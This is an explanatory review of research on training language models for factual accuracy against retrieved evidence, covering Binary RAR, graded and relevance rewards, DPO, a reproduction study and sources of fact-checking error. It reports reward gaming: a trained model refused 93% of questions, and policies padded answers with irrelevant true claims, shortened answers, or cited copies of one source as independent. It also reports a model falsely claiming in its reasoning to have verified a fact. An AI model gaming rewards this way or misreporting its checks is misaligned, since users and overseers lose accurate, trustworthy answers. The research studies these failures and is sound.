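4. If the retrieved documents conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. If they agree, does the answer avoid overstating what they support? If they conflict, does it attribute each view to its source?
6. Where there is a conflict, does the answer give proper weight to authority, date and consistency?

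The label is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes all that apply. Karen Lindholt's biography fails at question 3 if it cites three websites for 1881 and all three copied the same encyclopedia.

This fault was common. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had all passed a correctness check. A third cited several pages that came from too few independent sources. Only two failed question 6, so ordinary answers provided almost no examples of that failure to learn from.

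The researchers added documents to real search results where necessary, for instance to create a conflict, and rewrote each answer so that it either failed a chosen question or passed them all. This gave 4,607 training examples, which they split into 17,477 separate judgements.

At first, a simple rule based on date format, tidy text and length found 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A reward model could have used the same signs to predict the label without comparing any evidence. The researchers therefore matched each added document's formatting to that of the others, inserted it at a random position and added the same number of documents to every set of results. They also asked for a neutral tone, because about 81% of early answers that failed question 6 had used emphatic wording.

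They trained small Qwen3 models first to imitate a larger model's correct judgements, then with reinforcement learning on the known labels. On a benchmark of 1,160 examples, the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6% but has 80 times as many parameters.

Training on constructed examples also worked better than training on answers a model wrote normally, by 12.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that some kinds of error may hardly appear in a set of natural answers. However, the comparison favours the constructed data, because the researchers built the benchmark the same way.

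### Whether the policy's gain was independently confirmed

Zhao and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy, Qwen3-8B. They kept the retrieved documents fixed, so the policy could improve only by using them better. Its reward was the label rescaled from 0 to 1, with no reward for factual correctness. Over 200 training steps, the policy wrote about 102,000 answers based on search results for only 2,624 questions, so searching once per question required far less retrieval than searching for every answer would have.

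Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the policy's answers to 512 other questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 2.83 | 4.19 |
| Answers without a valid citation (label 1) | 36.3% | 3.9% |
| Answers labelled 5 to 7 | 19.1% | 40.2% |
| Answers labelled 7 | 4.9% | 9.8% |

Gemini, an outside judge that did not supply the training reward, therefore confirmed the gain, at least by this measure. But it applied the same six questions and had helped screen the benchmark used to test the reward model. If the questions give credit for something unhelpful, Gemini's scores would not show it.

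Much of the improvement came from adding citations. Among answers with a valid citation, the average label rose from 3.88 before training to 4.32 afterwards. If that average had stayed at 3.88 and only the share of answers without valid citations had fallen, the overall average would still have risen to 3.77, about two thirds of the actual gain. The rest of the gain suggests that the policy also handled its sources somewhat better.

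A policy can also raise its label dishonestly by presenting copies of one source as independent confirmation. If all the supporting documents share one origin, no honest answer can score above 3, so a higher label would mean that either the judge made a mistake or the policy had learned to do this.

Zhao and colleagues say they measured the use of evidence, not factual accuracy. An answer could pass every question and still be false if its independent sources were all wrong.

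### Mislabelled tests of reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Malik and colleagues warn that the highest-scoring model may not be the best for training, because results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. The benchmark labels may also be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for such errors. They gave the questions to 114 models and looked for cases where stronger models were less likely to choose the answer marked correct. Their formula for the probability that a model chooses it is

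$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability is near c for very weak models and near d for very strong ones. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the fit with d at 0 matched the models' answers better, they flagged the label as suspicious.

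Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding the unclear ones, 95% had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 made these judgements using the outputs of several strong models, so they are not equivalent to a full human check.

Some of the confirmed errors were in RewardBench 2. In an example from the original RewardBench, the answer marked correct says that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan, while the one marked wrong contains sensible advice about hierarchy, titles and punctuality.

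One common cause of wrong labels was assigning them by rule. A benchmark may mark an answer wrong because a model was told to put an error in it, even if that answer is still the better of the two. Reward models trained on corrupted or revised answers can learn the same kind of mistake, since their training labels also depend on how the answers were produced.

Most reward models did not tend to agree with the labels that the audit identified as wrong. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for other reward models. It also had the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' results and scored 84.6% on the factuality set. Its training data may have accidentally included benchmark questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, but in either case its high scores may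 partly reflect the benchmarks' mistakes.

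## Rewarding answers by direct check, without a rewrite: Binary RAR

A developer can train a policy against evidence without corrected answers, stored pairs, or a trained reward model. A verifier checks each answer as soon as the policy writes it, and the verdict is the reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built a simple system of this kind, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. An answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise.

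### How Binary RAR scores an answer

The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose replies contained checkable facts. They searched Google using each stored reply, saved up to ten web pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. Training then needs no further web searches:

1. The policy, Qwen3-8B or the smaller Qwen3-4B, writes eight answers to a prompt.
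2. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acts as the verifier. It reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. A training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

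The strength of the push on answer i is its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If two of eight biographies of Karen Lindholt contain no contradiction, the mean reward is 0.25, so those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight contain a contradiction, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal about accuracy. When only 5% of a policy's answers are free of contradictions, this happens in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses Binary RAR as a baseline, describes Binary RAR's signal as sparse but robust.

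The paper's abstract describes a reward for entirely correct answers, but the verifier's instructions are looser. They also give 1 to an answer with claims that the passages don't mention, and they don't count omissions as errors. This leniency helps when the search returns irrelevant passages, because all eight answers then earn 1 and the policy is not pushed away from true claims that the search failed to cover.

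### Why a yes-or-no reward

A policy can raise a graded reward, such as the share of claims the evidence supports, without correcting any errors. The original Lindholt biography has four supported claims out of five, so it scores 0.8. If the policy adds five safe statements, such as that Denmark is in Europe, the score rises to 0.9 even though the birth year is still wrong. Under Binary RAR, both versions earn 0 until the policy corrects or drops the year.

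Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three rewards that lie between the two designs:

- They turned the graded score into a yes or no by setting a threshold of 0.5. The policy still responded to style, and the quality of its general answers fell.
- They graded answers by the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The policy wrote statements that were correct but less relevant.
- They asked the same verifier for a rating from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles.

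They conclude that the reward works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit.

The 2026 conference abstract of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical argument, that the method makes answers with errors less likely while leaving the distribution of error-free answers unchanged. This follows from the formula for the best policy that DPO also starts from. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt,

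$$\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_0(y' \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))/\beta}$$

If both answers earn 1, the exponent is zero and their relative probability doesn't change. A graded reward would change that probability whenever one answer scored higher. This result holds at the ideal end point of training, which real training only approximates.

### Results against imitation, DPO and graded rewards

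For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models in other ways, two of which began with the model writing eight answers to each prompt. VeriScore scored each answer by extracting its checkable claims and verifying them one by one. The researchers then trained the model either to imitate the best answer or, with DPO, on the pair with the largest difference in accuracy, provided that the lengths differed by less than 10%. As in FactTune, the model itself wrote both answers in a pair, so the experiment does not compare Binary RAR with rewriting.

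The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns give the percentage of claims that the evidence did not support, in biographies and in texts on a wider range of subjects. The next two give the percentage of wrong answers to short questions, where the model could say "I don't know". PopQA covers people and things of varying fame, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. Lower is better in the first four columns, and higher is better in the last two.

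| Training | Biographies | Other subjects | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitation | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
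| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR reduced errors most in every column. The gain on long answers is more convincing because the test was stricter than the training reward, counting a claim as an error if the evidence didn't mention it. Rewarding general quality, as rated by a language model without documents, increased errors on long answers.

Most of Binary RAR's lead over DPO on long answers seems to come from checking new answers during training, since training with the graded reward does this too and achieves most of the same improvement. Averaged over the two kinds of long answer, the share of unsupported claims was 53.4% with DPO, 40.6% with the graded reward and 37.5% with Binary RAR. The yes-or-no reward made more difference on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where the graded reward lowered the score by 12.5 points. For Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR also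 had a larger advantage over the graded reward on long answers, with 37.7% of claims unsupported compared with 46.9%.

The general skills held up. Qwen3-4B's average score across ten tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2. These scores are not a fully independent check, because the researchers used the same tests to decide when to stop training, ending a run if any score fell by more than a tenth.

Binary RAR also made biographies much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the drop was in wrong or unsupported claims.

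On short questions, the policy learned to say "I don't know", which it did for 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Wrong answers on PopQA fell by 44.4 percentage points (described in the abstract as "44.4% fewer", though the relative fall is 62%), while right answers fell by only about 2.4 points. When the researchers told the policy to guess, it scored 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

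The reward explains why the refusals were selective. "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a right answer, so a policy that usually gets a question right gains little by refusing instead. If it nearly always gets the question wrong, refusals are almost the only answers it produces that earn any reward.

### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first version August 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept a graded reward and tried to close its loopholes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before answering. Existing reasoning models had done worse on factual questions than comparable models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 44.7% precision on six test sets, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

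Their reward has three parts:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

T is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and F is the number that search results support. The first term of the reward is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, b is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

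The third part addresses a problem from early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a policy replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but almost none of the detail was about Wildes.

The table compares rewards, averaged over the six test sets. All the trained models first imitated the most accurate of their own sampled answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's answers over the untrained model's.

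| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Precision reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
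| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the best factual scores but the least preferred answers, because the policy padded its answers with correct general statements. The relevance term fixed this but lowered precision by a few points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version that rewards precision and relevance, with no separate term for detail, as their main model.

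In an example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model named no staff but gave the hospital's street address, which the untrained model had left out. Its written reasoning included a claim that it had verified the address before, although it had no search tool and could only have recalled the address.

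These results matter for Binary RAR's main comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues mention no relevance term in describing their graded baseline, so its AlpacaEval score may have fallen more because the reward was incomplete than because it was graded. A direct test would use the same model, prompts and relevance check with both rewards.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the answers. They used different models for training and testing, but both relied on VeriScore's method of extracting and searching for claims. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rebuilt this training, the reward rose by a net 0.014 over 400 steps.

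### Shorter answers after DPO

DPO on factual pairs can train a policy to write shorter answers. Removing a false claim makes an answer both more accurate and shorter, so the more accurate answer in a pair is often the shorter one. According to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the policy learns this difference in length and writes much shorter answers, but they give no figures. This doesn't always happen; FactTune's Llama-2 biographies contained more correct claims after training.

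To prevent it, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10% and whose precision differed by more than 10 points. The policy trained on these pairs wrote more supported claims than the untrained model, so the filter kept answers detailed. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, so matching lengths did not stop the answers from getting worse in other ways.

DPO had almost the same precision as the main model (67.8% against 68.1%). The main model's answers were preferred far more often, but its reward included relevance, which the DPO pairs did not take into account. With a reward for precision alone, the preference rate was 43.5%, so checking new answers accounts for at most about 6 points of the 17-point gap. The relevance term added the other 11. A developer using DPO could apply a similar check to the pairs, as Lin and colleagues did in FLAME.

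### Rewarding individual claims

Binary RAR gives the whole answer one reward, so one wrong birth year also makes the four true claims around it less likely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, attached rewards to individual claims instead. In their method, RLFH, the policy splits its own answer into claims, checks each against Wikipedia and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. A program then finds where each claim ends in the text and places its reward there. In the Lindholt biography, "1871" would receive a penalty and "botanist" would receive a reward.

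Claims the policy cannot verify count against it, as false claims do. Each sentence also earns a reward for informativeness, which increases with each useful claim, but by less each time. This reward discourages the policy from refusing to answer or writing only a few words.

Llama-3.1-8B's average FActScore on three datasets rose from 63.9 before training to 64.7 with one reward per answer, 66.9 with one per sentence and 68.6 with one per claim. These results do not necessarily contradict Binary RAR's success, because Wen and colleagues' single reward was a sum of all the claim scores, not a yes or no, and they did not test general skills. The informativeness term did not fully prevent models from leaving prompts unanswered. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of the biography prompts before training and 59% afterwards.

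### Direct reward compared with rewriting

A direct reward does not include the right answer. If the policy writes 1871 and gets a reward of 0, it can learn that 1881 is correct only by writing that date itself, as with FactTune. Even if it does, Binary RAR gives the same reward to a biography that leaves out the year. A reviser can take 1881 from a document, but if the policy has never learned that date, training on it risks the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found. Direct rewards avoid this risk because the policy trains only on its own answers.

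As the policy changes during training, a verifier that checks every answer can catch new mistakes that stored pairs don't cover. For example, training on a stored pair may stop the policy from writing 1871, but the pair contains no correction if the policy starts writing 1891 instead. Developers could get some of the same benefit from rewriting by collecting new answers and revising them between rounds of training.

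Each yes-or-no check takes little compute, but training needs many of them. Binary RAR's verifier reads each answer once, without splitting it into claims, and checks two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. A typical run has 2,000 steps, each with eight answers to each of 16 prompts, so it requires 256,000 checks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced VeriScore's time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but their verifier used 32 high-end graphics processors. EVER took longer per answer, but its developers trained on only 10,000 pairs. Developers can also reuse stored pairs to train another model, whereas they have to repeat direct checking for each new policy.

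If every sampled answer to a prompt contains an error, Binary RAR gives them all a reward of 0 and the model has nothing to learn from, but a reviser can still correct each answer and pair it with the original. Chen, Asai and colleagues considered using the yes-or-no score to build pairs for DPO, but too many prompts had answers that all scored the same, so they used VeriScore instead.

### An answer that states nothing

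A no-contradiction rule gives full marks to an answer with no checkable claims. The table shows scores for five invented answers to the request for Karen Lindholt's biography. The last column uses only the precision part of the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

| Answer | Binary RAR | F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with 1871 | 0 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| The same with 1881 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
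| The same without a birth year | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| The corrected text, plus an invented claim about forty mosses that no passage mentions | 1 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| "Karen Lindholt's life meant different things to different people." | 1 | 0/1 = 0 |

Binary RAR gives the empty sentence the same reward as the correct biography, but the graded formula scores them differently. The +1 in the graded formula also slightly favours longer accurate answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with 20 scores 0.95. This may help explain why the precision reward increased detail in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, even though they warned that it could reduce it.

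Binary RAR's main safeguard against empty answers is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Qwen3 rarely answers a factual question with an empty sentence, so the penalty discourages it from starting to do so. The researchers also monitored scores on general tests and stopped a run when one fell too far, which should catch a policy whose answers become useless.

The penalty cannot fully prevent answers from getting shorter, even in the ideal case where error-free answers keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a policy writes a long biography 90% of the time and a one-line biography 10% of the time, and a tenth of the long ones and all the short ones are free of errors. Error-free long biographies then make up 9% of all answers, and error-free short ones make up 10%. If training removes all the answers with errors, the share of one-line biographies rises from 10% to 53%.

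Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this when they varied the penalty. At β = 0.001, the policy earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. But they used 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B model, which kept nearly all its correct claims, and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. The safe setting therefore seems to depend on the model, and a developer has to find it by checking what the answers still contain.

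## Independent tests of the gains and of the evidence

The teams that built these methods also measured nearly all of the reported gains, each with its own starting model, prompts and scoring. In October 2026, Pratuat Amatya, Vinay Setty, Venktesh V and Avishek Anand tried to reproduce some of these gains in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They rebuilt five methods, first under conditions close to the original ones and then on one shared model and test. They could not fully reproduce the results of any method, and none made the model clearly more accurate on the shared test.

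Two of the five have appeared already: FLAME, and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which the reproduction calls FactGRPO. The other three are:

- FactAlign labels answers and single sentences as good or bad according to how well search results support them. It trains on those labels without forming pairs.
- KnowRL trains a reasoning model with rewards for right answers, for admitting that it doesn't know, and for correct facts in its reasoning.
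- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, writes that estimate into the prompt, and bases the reward partly on it.

None of the five trains a policy on pairs of original and revised answers.

### Rebuilding the five methods

Some of the results use F1@K, a score that combines factual precision with the amount of information in an answer. If P is an answer's factual precision and S is its number of supported claims, then

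$$R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 24 has a precision of 0.5. At K = 20 its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.55.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore lead over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
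| FLAME | Answers preferred to the standard model's | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on the questions it answered | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its last stage | Average change in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

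Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's factual gain at about half its published size, but the factual preference pairs did not contribute to it. The FLAME model scored 54.6 on biographies after fine-tuning alone and 54.2 after DPO. It finished ahead because DPO lowered the standard model's score more, from 53.9 to 51.6. They did not reproduce FLAME's other claim, that the gain in accuracy did not reduce helpfulness, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred the FLAME model's answers only 37.7% of the time. They had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and its retired judge, which may explain part of the difference in the helpfulness result.

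FactAlign gave the best result. Its released model wrote fewer unsupported claims per answer than the model it started from (12.0 compared with 14.7) and slightly more supported ones. Its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). Retraining a smaller model failed, but that run left out the general preference data that FactAlign mixes in. FactAlign also reported a slight drop without that data.

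KnowRL's released model reached the published accuracy by answering hardly anything. It refused 93% of 500 questions, up from 10%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two. The score rose because it excludes refusals. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

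on average, which is more than 1 only if p is above two thirds. Four attempts to retrain the method ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. A fifth, which used the paper's learning rate and began with imitation training, did not.

The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number. Precision rose slightly, but the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a result far below the published one, and they treat the run as a test of what a tenth of the training achieves, not of whether the method works.

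They also wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied when the reproduction came out. The FAITH team sent missing training data for the last stage and confirmed that it no longer had that stage's settings for this model. The last stage uses retrieved documents to correct answers, which makes it the part of the five methods most like a reviser. The original FAITH gained about 10 points with this stage and 1.2 without it, so the reproduction left out the source of most of the gain.

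### The shared test

For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model, and kept the original weights fixed. VeriScore then checked about 490 biographies and 250 answers to other factual instructions against web search results. In the table, all numbers are percentages except those in the first column of numbers. "Relevant" means a claim counts only if it also addresses the prompt.

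| Training | Supported claims per biography | Biographies: precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1@20 | Other instructions: precision | Relevant precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 47.1 | 40.3 |
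| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 17.0 |

Only two improvements in these results were statistically significant, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. One was in FAITH's precision, which means little because its biographies averaged three words. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1@20, but its significance depends on the choice of K. The researchers set K to 20 because that was the median number of claims in an earlier group of models. Adding the final FactGRPO model to that group raises the median to 23, and at K = 23 the gain is no longer significant.

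Most of the changes came from imitation training, which four of the methods use before applying any reward or preference labels. After that stage alone, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH, and FAITH's average biography shrank from 274 words to three. The next stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and scores for long answers by less than 3 points, and none of these changes was significant. FENCE also starts by imitating its preferred texts, so anyone repeating it should test the model after each stage.

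### Supported claims about the wrong subject

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model trained without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. The full reward adds at most 0.1 for relevance, so a policy could still get high rewards for many such answers.

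Among the methods that wrote long answers, the share of biographies with at least one supported but irrelevant claim ranged from 36% for FactGRPO to 46%. Removing irrelevant claims cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other instructions. The untrained model lost 6.8 points on biographies, the largest drop, and 12.7 points on other instructions. FactGRPO lost the least on biographies but the most on other instructions.

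Amatya and colleagues conclude that the models exploited the rewards. Their figures show clearly that a policy could exploit FactGRPO's reward, but give only weak evidence that this short training run taught the policy to do so. The drops in precision are also upper limits, because the filter removed some relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the removed claims on which they agreed, only 55% were irrelevant.

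A reviser that changes one date adds no irrelevant claims. The risk of adding them is greater when a system replaces a claim the retrieved passages don't mention with one they support, as EVER can when it rewrites a sentence. The new claim may be true but irrelevant, and factual precision would still rise.

### What the reproduction implies for revised pairs

The shared test used one 8-billion-parameter model, small adapters and one training run per method, mostly with less training than in the original papers. It also changed an important part of FLAME by training the model on answers from Llama-2 70B instead of its own factual answers. The lack of a clear gain may therefore be due to the reduced training rather than the methods. Two of the four authors also work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that may have a commercial interest in the subject.

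The scores depend on the source of the evidence. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. FactGRPO then scored significantly higher than the untrained model. Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported, so many of the claims that failed the Wikipedia check were probably true.

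The study provides no direct evidence about revised pairs, but it gives a reason to distrust gains that only a method's own developers have measured. Most of the reported gains for EVER and FENCE were measured that way. The closest to an outside test is Xie and colleagues' comparison, which included EVER's method. In that comparison, training Llama 2 7B Chat on EVER's pairs raised its score by 4.1 points, compared with 10.5 to 17.1 in Kang and colleagues' own experiment. The two groups scored answers differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make an independent test worthwhile.

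### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A revised pair is only as reliable as the evidence and the verifier behind it. Kang and colleagues inspected details that EVER had labelled "not mentioned" and found that the usual reason was missing information in the evidence. For example, one detail said that Jorge Enríquez had earned his debut for Mexico's national team through his success in the Mexican league, but the passage mentioned only his first appearance, at a youth championship. A better verifier could not have settled this without another document. The inspection covered only this label, so it gives no error rate for details that EVER had labelled "supported" or "contradicted".

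Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured search errors separately from errors made afterwards. They had a 9-billion-parameter model check 293 claims twice. The claims came from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. In the first round, the model could search only evidence that human annotators had selected, so it was almost certain to find the right passage. In the second, it searched all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages.

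| Accuracy with | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected evidence | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |

In the first round, a single search returned all the annotators' evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even with this evidence, the model gave the wrong verdict on 56 of the 226, about one in four, not counting a few technical failures.

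One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's written reasoning ended by rejecting the claim as false, but its verdict was "supported". A rule that compares verdicts with passages then changed the verdict to "not enough information". Across all 293 claims, such rules made ten right verdicts wrong and corrected five wrong ones. One rule looked for reporting verbs and treated "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states".

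In the same round, 34 claims that the annotators had judged true or false were labeled "not enough information", although the retrieved passages contained all the evidence needed to judge 33 of them. A "not mentioned" label can mean that the search failed, as it mostly did for EVER, or that the verifier failed. A system that deletes every claim with that label will delete some that its retrieved passages confirm.

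Larger models did not solve this. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages, and the models classified between 8% and 38% of the claims labelled true or false as "not enough information", depending on the model. The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, below the 27- and 122-billion-parameter models from the same family.

With the full collections, the opposite mistake became common. The two Wikipedia sets include 65 claims that annotators labelled "not enough information", and the model judged 48 of them true or false. Some of these verdicts may be right and the annotations wrong, but the researchers did not check. If a verifier wrongly reports a contradiction, the reviser changes a claim that the evidence does not refute.

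Letting the model search repeatedly did not clearly improve accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches used about 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of one. Its accuracy was 4 points higher on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, all within the margin of error. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, its accuracy was 1.5 points lower, also within the margin of error.

In the first round, 20 of the 293 verdicts also changed by chance when identical requests were sent again. The researchers had used these claims while developing their system, so its accuracy on new claims may differ.

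### Outdated, conflicting and wrong documents

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, wrongly confirmed the statement that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal when asked to check it. Enrique Lores had become CEO five months earlier. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them, and it cited an old article on PayPal's site.

The example comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. Luna answered without opening a page 54% of the time when it used its own search tool. When given a fixed list of ten results, Luna and six other model configurations did so between 3% and 76% of the time. Answers based only on the short extracts in a results list were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had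 opened. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models, since the least accurate one also opened the fewest pages.

A second test gives clearer evidence that access to the page matters. The researchers gave three models about 50 statements naming an athlete's former club. Each model either searched for the current club or received the athlete's Wikipedia page in its prompt.

| Outdated statements accepted | Model searches | Page in the prompt |
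|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

EVER, RARR and FENCE give the verifier evidence directly, so they should avoid many of these failures. The smallest model still accepted 8 of 49 outdated statements when given the right page, which makes small verifiers risky. RARR also gives its verifier only a four-sentence passage for each question, which may leave out a later change.

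Walters and colleagues examined the models' internal processing on prompts much like those a reviser receives. Each prompt contained a text naming a player's old club and a page naming the new one. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly, the new club ranked higher partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page therefore affected the model's processing without changing its answer. A reviser could fail in the same way and leave the outdated claim in place.

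An outdated document can do more harm by reversing a pair. Suppose the policy correctly names Lores and the search returns the old PayPal article. A verifier that reads the article accurately will report a contradiction, the reviser will change Lores to Chriss, and the outdated answer will become the chosen one. Stored pairs can also go out of date. A pair with Chriss as the chosen answer was correct in February 2026 but wrong from 1 March, when Lores took over.

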